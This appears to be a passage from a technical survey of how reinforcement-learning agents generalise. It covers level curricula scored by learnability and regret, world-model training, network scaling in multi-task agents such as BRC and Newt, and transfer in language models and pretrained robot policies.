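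In games that end in success or failure, a curriculum can choose levels without using the critic's errors. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) score each level by its *learnability*, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's current success rate. The first factor is the chance that an attempt yields a success to learn from, and the second is how much the agent could still improve. The product is zero for levels the agent always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds in half its attempts. It is also the variance of an attempt's outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

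For the three levels from the start of the section, dividing each score by their sum, 0.36, gives the sampling shares:

| Success rate | Learnability | Share of practice | Share under uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 5% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 25% | 33% |

The nearly solved level gets more than four times as much practice as the nearly impossible one.

Rutherford and colleagues use a cruder version, *Sampling For Learnability*. It tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of the practice levels come from this set and half are new random ones. Then it repeats the search.

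The drawback is that measuring *p* accurately takes many attempts. An agent that solves a level 2% of the time has an 82% chance of failing all ten test attempts, which makes the level look impossible. Extra attempts take little time in a simulator that runs thousands of copies on a graphics card, but not in every environment. The score also requires each attempt to end in clear success or failure. For other rewards, Rutherford and colleagues and *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) point to the variance of the returns as the natural equivalent.

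Practising at the right difficulty does not guarantee steady progress. The Kinetix agents that stalled with 2,048 parallel copies were already training with a rule that favoured levels they solved about half the time.

### Generating levels to suit the agent

A curriculum can also generate new levels. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this approach *unsupervised environment design* in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The developer leaves some features of the environment unspecified, such as wall positions, and a program sets them to suit the agent's current ability.

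Random settings rarely produce anything interesting, because scattered blocks almost never form a maze. Rewarding the generator for the agent's failures does not work either, because the easiest way to make the agent fail is to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues instead reward the generator for the agent's *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets:

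$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)$$

Here θ is the level, π the agent's policy, π*_θ the best policy for that level, and *U* the expected return. Regret is zero on impossible levels, because even the best policy fails, and on mastered levels, because the agent already plays them perfectly.

An agent that minimises its worst-case regret will provably succeed on every solvable level if some single policy could do so and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart.

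Since the best possible return on a level is usually unknown, PAIRED trains a second agent on the same levels and uses that agent's return as a stand-in. If the second agent's best attempt earns 0.9 and the first agent averages 0.3, the estimated regret is the gap between the two, 0.6. The level generator and the second agent both learn to increase this gap, and the first agent learns to reduce it. In tests on unfamiliar mazes, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on random or worst-case levels.

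Trained generators have since struggled to keep their levels varied. Methods that search through random levels and replay the best ones usually did better, according to Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Another method, ACCEL, makes small edits to high-scoring levels, such as moving an object (*Beyond Fixed Tasks*, 2025).

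### Why regret is hard to estimate

Replay methods have no second agent, so they estimate regret from the agent's own results. *Positive value loss* is PLR's score with the negative errors set to zero. *Maximum Monte Carlo* takes the highest return the agent has achieved on the level and subtracts the critic's average prediction over the episode.

Rutherford and colleagues tested both estimates, maximum Monte Carlo and positive value loss, on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation simulator, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo was unrelated to learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but it was so noisy that it was also high on levels the agent had mastered. Much of the training therefore went to levels the agent could already solve. The researchers suspect the critic is the cause, because the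 robot senses only nearby obstacles and the critic cannot judge its position well.

Regret itself worked better. When the search considered only solvable levels and scored each by 1 − *p*, which is close to true regret in this setting, the agents did as well as with learnability. The same score did badly once the search included impossible levels, because it ranks them highest.

Each agent was tested on 10,000 sampled solvable levels, and the levels where it did worst were replayed to rule out bad luck. With one robot, all methods had similar success rates over the whole set, but agents trained on levels selected by learnability did better on their worst levels. With four robots, selecting levels by learnability clearly worked best, and none of the regret-based methods beat random sampling. The agents had an unlimited supply of training levels, so these gains probably come more from better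 learning than from less memorising.

Regret can be a poor guide for choosing levels even when it is measured exactly. Suppose the goal lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one. The best policy for that level opens the correct door, but an agent that cannot tell the doors apart fails half the time, however long it practises. A generator that maximises regret may keep producing such levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning then stalls, although the agent could still improve on other levels. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, continues learning on those. Learnability has the same weakness in this example, since it is highest when the success rate is 50%.

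Mead and colleagues studied mazes that sometimes contain a locked door and a key. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so the rare mazes that require the key are the ones worth training on. Positive value loss tends to miss them because it favours levels where the agent does better than the critic predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo misses them because it needs the agent to have done well on a level at least once.

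Their alternative, *maximised negative advantage*, gives higher scores to levels where the agent reaches a promising position and then fails to make use of it. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.8 when the agent reaches the door with the key, but the agent then fails. If the critic is right and the maze is deterministic, a return of 0.8 was achievable, so the regret is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The actual score averages such comparisons over the whole episode. An overoptimistic critic could give impossible mazes high scores, so the method gives a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved.

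They also changed the generator to add each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, so the generator gets feedback on individual choices instead of one score for the finished maze. The new estimate improved every method they tried it with. Together, the two changes matched or beat replay methods in small mazes and did much better in large ones, where random search rarely finds a useful level.

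### Keeping generated levels close to the target

Garcin and colleagues address distributional shift by making the generator imitate the levels that matter. They tested this in a MiniGrid task where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Moss grows more densely near the goal and lava is more common far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. A generator that places tiles at random also produces levels where moss leads away from the goal, which teach the agent the opposite habit.

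One method starts with 512 correct levels and trains a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses levels into short codes and rebuilds the levels from those codes. Blending the codes of two levels gives a new level that usually follows the same rules. The method keeps only generated levels that the agent has solved at least once, and it gradually increases their share of practice from zero.

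Its agents earned about 1.2 times the return of the next best method on 2,048 held-out levels, and solved three times as many levels when these were nine times larger than those in training. Agents trained by ordinary environment design had small generalisation gaps because they scored badly on the 512 original levels as well as the held-out ones. Starting ACCEL from the same 512 levels did not prevent this, since its edits soon made the levels too different from the originals.

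The method needs a description of each level, such as the position of every tile, so it does not work directly on Procgen, where an experimenter can choose only the seed.

### Levels written by a language model or imagined by a world model

Recent work has changed where the levels come from. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a foundation model to write levels as program code and selects which ones to keep by their learnability.

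In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained the agent only inside a world model, never in the game itself. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million steps of expert, mediocre and random play on 200 levels. They then trained the world model on these recordings to predict the next image from the last four images and actions.

A "level" here is a recorded starting image together with the number of steps, from 5 to 22, that the world model generates from it. Half the time the program picks a random start and length, and otherwise it uses PLR to replay a stored pair. The table gives returns on new levels of the real games, averaged over three runs. The first column shows the best of six methods that learned from the recordings without a world model.

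| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random choice | World model, PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Choosing practice at random inside the world model worked little better than using no world model, so most of the improvement came from the curriculum. In CoinRun, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) began to favour longer imagined episodes after about four million steps, which is consistent with a shift towards harder practice.

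The agents were still weak. Their Heist score is below the score Keshari measured for random play, and their Maze score is barely above a blind agent's. These scores cover only new levels, so we cannot tell from them whether the agents learned the training levels better or transferred better to new ones. This version of PLR counts only positive critic errors, which biases it towards unexpectedly good outcomes, a bias that Mead and colleagues criticise. A different way of scoring levels might find more useful practice in the same world model.

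## Do larger networks, more tasks or pretraining remove the difficulty?

Most of the agents described so far have fairly small networks that start from random weights. Language models improved greatly when researchers made them larger and trained them on more varied data. Since 2025, several groups have tried the same approach with reinforcement-learning agents.

### Wider networks on Procgen

The 2019 Procgen paper gave an early sign that network size matters. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents with four networks: the small Nature-CNN, the standard IMPALA-CNN, and versions of the IMPALA-CNN with two and four times as many channels. (A channel is a map of where in the image the network has detected one kind of pattern.) Each channel receives input from every channel in the layer before it, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of channels, and the widest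 network had about 16 times as many weights as the standard one.

The Procgen study tested all four networks under both of the benchmark's protocols. Wider networks learned faster when agents trained on the full distribution of levels, and did better on new levels when agents trained on 500 levels. Some games benefited much more than others. The Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train, although in the earlier CoinRun study it had solved about 89% of its training levels when trained on 16,000.

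Wider networks clearly help agents learn. It is harder to tell whether they also reduce memorisation, because an agent that learns a game better usually scores higher on new levels too.

Factors other than network size also matter. *Impoola* outperformed a standard network that had more weights, and Jia and colleagues' BigFish generalist, which had stopped improving, got better with demonstrations from specialists and no extra weights. If a larger network helps in such a case, it probably does so by making a better policy easier to find.

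### A plain network against specialised designs on Meta-World

Many of the best Meta-World results come from specialised networks such as soft modularisation, PaCo and MOORE, which often have more weights than the plain networks they are compared with. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extra weights could explain the gains.

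Their plain network had three hidden layers and a separate output for each task's actions. They widened its layers until it had about as many weights as the specialised design it was being compared with, but no more. They trained both with SAC for 2 million steps per task, ten times each. The plain network matched or beat all three specialised designs on MT10 and MT50. Widening it further improved its results, with diminishing returns, but adding a fourth hidden layer did not help.

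McLean and colleagues compared only the structure of the networks. They left out the training rules that some of the original methods include, such as the stabilising steps that had raised PaCo's score on MT10, so the experiment does not show that a wide plain network beats the complete PaCo method.

They also tested whether the actor or the critic needs the extra width. Starting with both 1,024 units wide, they shrank one to 400 or 200 units and left the other unchanged. On MT10, agents with a small actor did about as well as before, but agents with a small critic did much worse. One plausible reason is that the critic has to predict returns for many different actions in every task, while the actor only has to choose a good one. The result agrees with MTBench, which found gradient conflict in the critic but not in the actor.

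Training on more tasks also seemed to reduce plasticity loss in large networks. McLean and colleagues counted *dormant* units, which stay almost inactive and are a common sign of plasticity loss. On MT10, wider networks had more of them, up to the largest width of 4,096 units per layer. On MT50, even the widest networks had almost none. Results on a set of 25 tasks fit the same pattern. The researchers suggest that ten tasks are too few to keep all of a large network in use, whereas 50 tasks are enough.

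This is indirect evidence about plasticity, because the researchers did not test whether the networks could still learn a new task. On MT10, success rates rose with width even as dormant units became more common, so dormancy did no obvious harm there. Still, the result makes it less likely that the generalist plateaued because variety alone reduced its plasticity. If variety had that effect, the agents with 50 tasks should have had the most dormant units.

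### BRC, a critic with up to a billion weights

The most thorough test of network size is *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025). Its method, BRC, makes three changes to SAC, all to the critic or to how it distinguishes tasks.

The critic is very large. Simply widening an ordinary critic makes it worse, so they use a design called BroNet. It combines shortcuts past some layers with layer normalisation. The depth stays at two blocks while the width varies:

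| Width of each block | Weights, approximately |
|---|---|
| 256 | 1 million |
| 512 | 4 million |
| 1,024 | 16 million |
| 2,048 | 64 million |
| 4,096 | 256 million |
| 8,192 | 1 billion |

The critic also learns by classification, because the usual squared error lets tasks with large returns dominate. It divides the range of possible returns into *N* evenly spaced values,

$$z_i=v_{\min}+\frac{(i-1)(v_{\max}-v_{\min})}{N-1},$$

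and predicts a probability for each. With a range from −10 to 10 and five values, these would be −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. A critic that gives probability 0.5 to both 5 and 10 predicts an average return of 7.5. It learns with the *cross-entropy* loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to what happened. The gradient at each of its outputs is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which always lies between −1 and 1. A task that pays thousands of points therefore cannot produce far larger gradients there than a task that pays ten.

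This requires the returns of every task to fit into the same range. BRC therefore rescales the rewards of task *i*:

$$r_i' = \frac{r_i\,V_{\max}}{G_i+\lambda_i}$$

Here *G*_*i* is the largest absolute return the agent has seen in the task so far, *V*_max is the top of the critic's range, and λ_*i* leaves room for SAC's bonus for random behaviour. Ignoring λ, if *V*_max is 10 and the largest returns in two tasks are 1,200 and 10, the first task's rewards are divided by 120 and the second's stay the same.

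Finally, BRC gives each task an *embedding*, a list of 32 numbers that it adds to the agent's observation. The numbers start out meaningless, and training adjusts them along with the network's weights to make the critic's predictions more accurate, so tasks that need similar predictions can end up with similar embeddings. In a plot of the embeddings for a mixture of robots, tasks with similar robot bodies formed clusters. The usual alternative, a separate output layer for each task, cannot represent that two tasks are nearly the same.

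### One agent against many specialists

Nauman and colleagues tested BRC on 283 tasks from five benchmarks with a single set of hyperparameters. No single agent learned all 283. They trained one agent for each group of related tasks, including these:

| Group | Tasks | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, simulated dog | 4 | 500,000 |
| Walking and running, simulated humanoid | 3 | 500,000 |
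| Meta-World | 50 | 500,000 |
| HumanoidBench, medium | 9 | 1 million |
| HumanoidBench, hard (robot with hands) | 20 | 2 million |
| Robot hand manipulating different shapes | 85 | 1 million |

Averaged over these 171 tasks, ordinary SAC did worse when one agent learned a whole group of tasks than when each task had its own agent. With BRC, the shared agent matched or beat BRC agents trained on one task each, and it also beat strong single-task methods by other researchers. On Procgen, by contrast, Jia and colleagues found that specialists did better than a shared agent.

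On the hard HumanoidBench group, the shared agent needed about half as many steps per task as the best single-task agents and about 40 times fewer weight updates. It needed fewer updates largely because it learned from 20 tasks in parallel, making one set of updates where 20 separate agents would make 20, and took half the steps. However, it also saw far more data in total than any single-task agent, so the comparison shows that practice on one task helped with others, but not that the agent could learn from little data.

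Larger critics needed more varied data to be useful. On the nine medium humanoid tasks, single-task agents stopped improving at about 64 million weights, while the shared agent was still improving beyond 250 million. When agents were trained on three, six or nine of these tasks, those trained on more tasks scored higher on the three that all of them had practised, especially with the largest critics.

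Gradient conflict also became less frequent as the critic grew. Nauman and colleagues conclude that large networks can at least partly replace methods such as PCGrad. But conflict also declined in agents trained on a single task, so some of the decline is unrelated to differences between tasks. BRC scored higher than PCGrad and PaCo on Meta-World, but the PCGrad and PaCo scores came from an earlier publication whose networks were not matched to BRC's in size.

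They trained agents with every combination of the three changes on the nine medium humanoid tasks to find out which change mattered most. Removing any one lowered the score. They then calculated each change's *Shapley value*, its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the three changes. The large critic accounted for about 62% of the total improvement. This ablation compared a critic 4,096 units wide with one 512 units wide, a difference of roughly 250 million weights, so a smaller increase would presumably have contributed less.

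Nauman and colleagues report that tasks with the same robot body usually help each other, but groups that mix different bodies sometimes show no benefit. In those cases BRC still learned, only a little more slowly. They do not know what decides whether two tasks help each other. ManiSkill's cabinets had the same robot and nearly the same task, yet practice on one seemed to help little with the next, so a shared body is evidently not enough for every algorithm to benefit.

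### World models for hundreds of tasks

Another approach gives the agent a world model. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) introduced MMBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks from ten sources, including 49 from Meta-World, 36 from ManiSkill3 and 27 Atari games. The paper's agent, Newt, learned all 200 tasks at once.

Each task has a written instruction that describes the robot's body and the goal. A pretrained language network turns the instruction into a list of numbers, which Newt receives together with the state. Numbering the tasks would also tell them apart, but the agent couldn't represent a new task that way. Newt then predicts how the state and reward will change under different actions and uses these predictions to plan its next action.

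Exploring 200 tasks from scratch would be very slow, so Newt also learns from 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, which come from 200 separate agents trained on one task each. It uses them in four ways:

- It trains the whole network on the demonstrations before it starts to practise.
- It keeps its early plans close to the actions of the pretrained policy, then relaxes this constraint over the first 12% of training.
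- It draws half of the data in every update from the demonstrations.
- It gives the policy an extra incentive to copy the recorded actions, because the critic's estimates are unreliable in some tasks.

After 100 million steps of practice, an average of 500,000 per task, Newt outperformed PPO, FastTD3 (a fast SAC-like algorithm), and agents that only imitated the demonstrations. But Newt still depended on specialists for its data, as did the method of Jia and colleagues.

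Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that such agents work because of planning. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to predict the next state, the reward and the end of the episode, as a world model does, but never plans with these predictions. It uses them only to train the part of the network that summarises the situation for the actor and the critic.

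Over the first 10 million steps, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of MMBench tasks and took less computing time. When one agent trained on all 200 tasks, MR.Q led early, with a normalised score of 0.11 against 0.08 after 2 million steps, but the two ended with similar scores. Hansen and colleagues designed Newt for ten times as much training. Even TD3, an older algorithm with neither a world model nor these predictions, matched or beat Newt in the four groups where the researchers tried it, so Newt may simply learn slowly at first.

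The same study tested PPO with four network sizes on two simulated robots, one task at a time. Larger networks helped little or not at all, and on one robot they sometimes did worse. PPO did better at every size when it was also trained to make the kind of predictions MR.Q makes. The reward gives the network only one number to learn from at each step, which was apparently too little for PPO to make use of the extra weights.

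### Is the physics easier to share than the policy?

If two tasks use the same robot, they may call for opposite actions in the same position, but the robot's joints respond in the same way in both. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, argue that this gives world models an advantage in learning many tasks. Let *d*_phys be the number of steps an agent needs to learn the physics and *d*_rew the number it needs to learn one task's reward. If an agent without a world model has to learn everything separately for each of *K* tasks, the totals are

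$$N_{\text{without}}\approx K\,(d_{\text{phys}}+d_{\text{rew}}),\qquad N_{\text{with}}\approx d_{\text{phys}}+K\,d_{\text{rew}}.$$

Suppose an agent needs 900,000 steps to learn the physics and 100,000 to learn each task's reward. Learning nine tasks would then take 9 million steps without a world model, because the agent would relearn the physics for each task, and 1.8 million steps with one.

The first formula assumes the worst case, that an agent without a world model shares nothing between tasks. BRC has no world model, yet it learned 20 humanoid tasks using half as many steps per task as specialists needed. The advantage of world models is therefore smaller than the formulas suggest, though it may still be substantial.

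The experiments support a weaker version of the claim. Liu and colleagues trained their agent, EZ-M, on HumanoidBench for 1 million steps. It solved or achieved the best result on seven of nine medium tasks and ten of 14 hard ones. It has 16 million weights, while the version of BRC they compared it with had a billion. EZ-M's scores also rose when it trained on four tasks instead of one, and rose again with nine. BRC did better on *sit-hard*, where the robot has to sit down. Liu and colleagues suspect that the world model has trouble predicting contact between parts of the robot's own body.

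The researchers also compared gradients between pairs of tasks. For walking and running, the gradients of EZ-M's components agreed more than those of BRC's actor and critic. For walking and crawling, EZ-M's gradients agreed much less. These two pairs illustrate the argument but are too few to establish it. When the researchers removed EZ-M's features one at a time, performance dropped most without the separate store of experience for each task, which keeps easy or high-reward tasks from crowding out the others. The balance between tasks therefore mattered at least as much as the physics they share.

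Games with different rules have no common physics, so some recent world models for Atari share only part of the network. After a short warm-up phase, *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups games whose gradients are similar and lets the games in each group share components. One agent trained on 26 Atari games averaged 110.4% of the human score, while 26 separate agents of an earlier design averaged 114.2% with twice as many weights in total. On Meta-World, the method reached a success rate of 74.5% within 300,000 steps.

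Pu and colleagues, whose mixture-of-experts network matched separate agents on Atari, also obtained comparable results on 18 robot control tasks and four text adventure games. On the control tasks, they then expanded the network during training. Once the agent had made enough progress, they stopped collecting data for the tasks it had mastered, froze the existing weights, and added small sets of new ones for the remaining tasks. The agent nearly matched separate agents while using 28.5% fewer steps.

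### Most of these agents know their task

These results are mainly about learning the training variations. Most of the agents know which task they face, and their main scores come from tasks they practised on, whereas an agent on a new Procgen level has neither advantage.

A few experiments do test new tasks. BRC's hand agent practised on 85 shapes, and Nauman and colleagues then gave it 29 new ones without changing any weights. A new shape has no embedding of its own, so the agent had to borrow one from a training shape. It did reasonably well with a randomly chosen embedding, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time when the researchers used about 300 steps of experience to pick the best one. It outperformed an earlier method that receives information about each object's geometry. This is good evidence that a large generalist can handle new variations of one task, though the agent needed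 a little practice with each object to get the best result.

Entirely new tasks are much harder. Obando-Ceron and colleagues took agents that had trained on 200 tasks for 10 million steps and tested them on 28 others.

| Steps of practice on each new task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Before practising the new tasks, both agents scored close to zero on them, even with instructions, though their earlier training may have made the later practice faster. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) studies a similar problem. It takes a world model that has learned 70 tasks from Meta-World and a robot control suite, and trains it on ten new ones while trying to preserve what it had already learned.

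The main evidence on the opposite case, a large network trained on many unlabelled levels of a single game, is still the 2019 Procgen experiment. BRC's five benchmarks do not include Procgen.

### Language models on generated problems

Pretraining might help with unseen variations more directly, because a language model has already learned a great deal before the first task. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) applies Procgen's idea to written problems, with more than 100 generators. One might produce equations, another puzzles about graphs. Each can produce a practically unlimited number of problems of adjustable difficulty and comes with a program that checks the answers, so the reward needs no human judgement.

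One study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with about 3 billion weights. In one experiment, the model practised on several kinds of problem from one category and was then tested on a new kind from the same category. The study repeated each experiment three times with the same 50 test problems.

| Category | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
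|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Algorithms | 52.3 | 59.7 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| Cognition | 40.3 | 42.3 |
| Games | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Accuracy improved everywhere, but the gains in cognition and games are tiny. With 50 problems, one more correct answer is worth two percentage points.

A second experiment trained the model on one category and tested it on others. A dash means Stojanovski and colleagues give no result for that combination.

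| Tested on | Before training (%) | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
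| Grid puzzles (ARC) | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Training on one category often improved scores in another. For example, training on games raised algebra scores from 23.8% to 45.6%. Scores on grid puzzles fell slightly, and scores on games hardly changed.

Some of the improvement may come from learning how to format answers. The training reward included a bonus for the correct format, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early progress to it. Only correct answers count in the test, but a checking program may fail to recognise a correct answer in the wrong format. Before training, the model solved 48.5% of the problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, so it should probably manage more than 0.8% in geometry. After training on generated mathematics problems, its MATH score rose to 58.2%. Another small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained only 1.1 points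 on MATH. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both models gained half a point, which is within the margin of error.

A simple curriculum also helped. The model practised spelling words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever its success rate passed 70% over 20 training steps. On 500 held-out words of all lengths, it did better than a model trained on random lengths from the start.

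Other researchers have seen less transfer. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) notes that most language models trained to reason with reinforcement learning train only on mathematics or code and excel only there. It instead trains on six areas at once. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents on multi-step tasks in environments whose observations and actions differed from those in training. Models with 3 and 7 billion weights gained an average of 3.32 and 3.44 points respectively in the new environments, far less than in the training environments, and some got worse.

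### Language models that play games

The closest parallel to Procgen is *GlyphBench*, a set of more than 360 game tasks that presents each scene as a grid of text characters with a legend. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on 100 of these tasks for 100 updates of 1,024 episodes each. That is about 1,000 episodes per task, whereas the agents in the CoinRun experiments played about two million episodes of a single game.

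The trained model scored higher on held-out seeds in all six families of games. It also scored 63.48% on Reasoning Gym problems, none of which were in its training. This was better than the model before training and copies trained on mathematics or code instead. The result suggests that practice on varied games can teach a pretrained model something it can use elsewhere. A Procgen agent could not take such a test, because it can only press buttons in one game.

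Pretraining did not remove the sensitivity to step size that Beukman and colleagues found in PPO. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a pretrained model on the game Snake for a fixed budget of 6,144 episodes, split into between 12 large updates and 192 small ones. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the number of updates made little difference. At 0.000005, many small updates did best and raised the final return on easy levels from 0.587 to 0.900. At 0.00001, returns collapsed towards zero.

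Larger models did better even without training on the games. The newer and larger Qwen3.8-27B did better than Qwen3.5-4B on 270 of 303 tasks. Long games were still hard for larger models. In Craftax, a survival game with nine floors to explore, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 15.8% of the maximum reward with its best settings, and GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4% in the only episode run.

Performance also depends heavily on how the game is presented. At one fixed setting, Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when given the character grid, 3.7% when given images and 0.3% when given the game's original text. A pretrained model may therefore score poorly because it has trouble reading the scene, much as an agent with an unsuitable image network can fail in Procgen.

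### Pretrained robot policies

Robot policies can also start from large pretrained networks. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with imitation of demonstrations for further training such a policy to pick up objects and put them down. *Vision* tests use unfamiliar tables and textures, *semantic* tests use new objects, containers and wordings of the instruction, and *execution* tests concern how the robot carries out the movement. Reinforcement learning led to better results than imitation in the semantic and execution tests and about equal results in the vision tests.

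*RLinf-VLA* (2025) reports results for the same three kinds of test in ManiSkill. Training starts from OpenVLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, or from a variant called OpenVLA-OFT. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Policy | Vision | Semantic | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, before reinforcement learning | 38.8 | 35.9 | 42.1 |
| OpenVLA with GRPO | 74.7 | 73.0 | 77.9 |
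| OpenVLA with PPO | 82.0 | 78.4 | 85.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, before reinforcement learning | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO | 84.7 | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with PPO | 92.1 | 64.8 | 73.6 |

Reinforcement learning at least doubled the success rate in nearly every case. PPO beat GRPO, which has no critic, in all six comparisons. Removing the critic had helped on Meta-World's 50 tasks, but the skills here are much more alike, so the critic may be easier to train.

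The semantic column comes closest to testing whether a robot can handle new objects, which was the original question in ManiSkill. OpenVLA trained with PPO succeeded in 78.4% of these tests, but they also change the containers and the wording, so the rate does not isolate the effect of new objects. These figures cover only unfamiliar conditions, so we can't tell how many of the failures would also have occurred on familiar scenes.

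The evidence is weaker for pretrained models than for agents trained from scratch. Most experiments on pretrained models compare a model's performance before and after reinforcement learning. Few also train specialists on the same variations, so it is unclear whether the trained generalists have reached the best performance their tasks allow or have plateaued below it, at a higher level.
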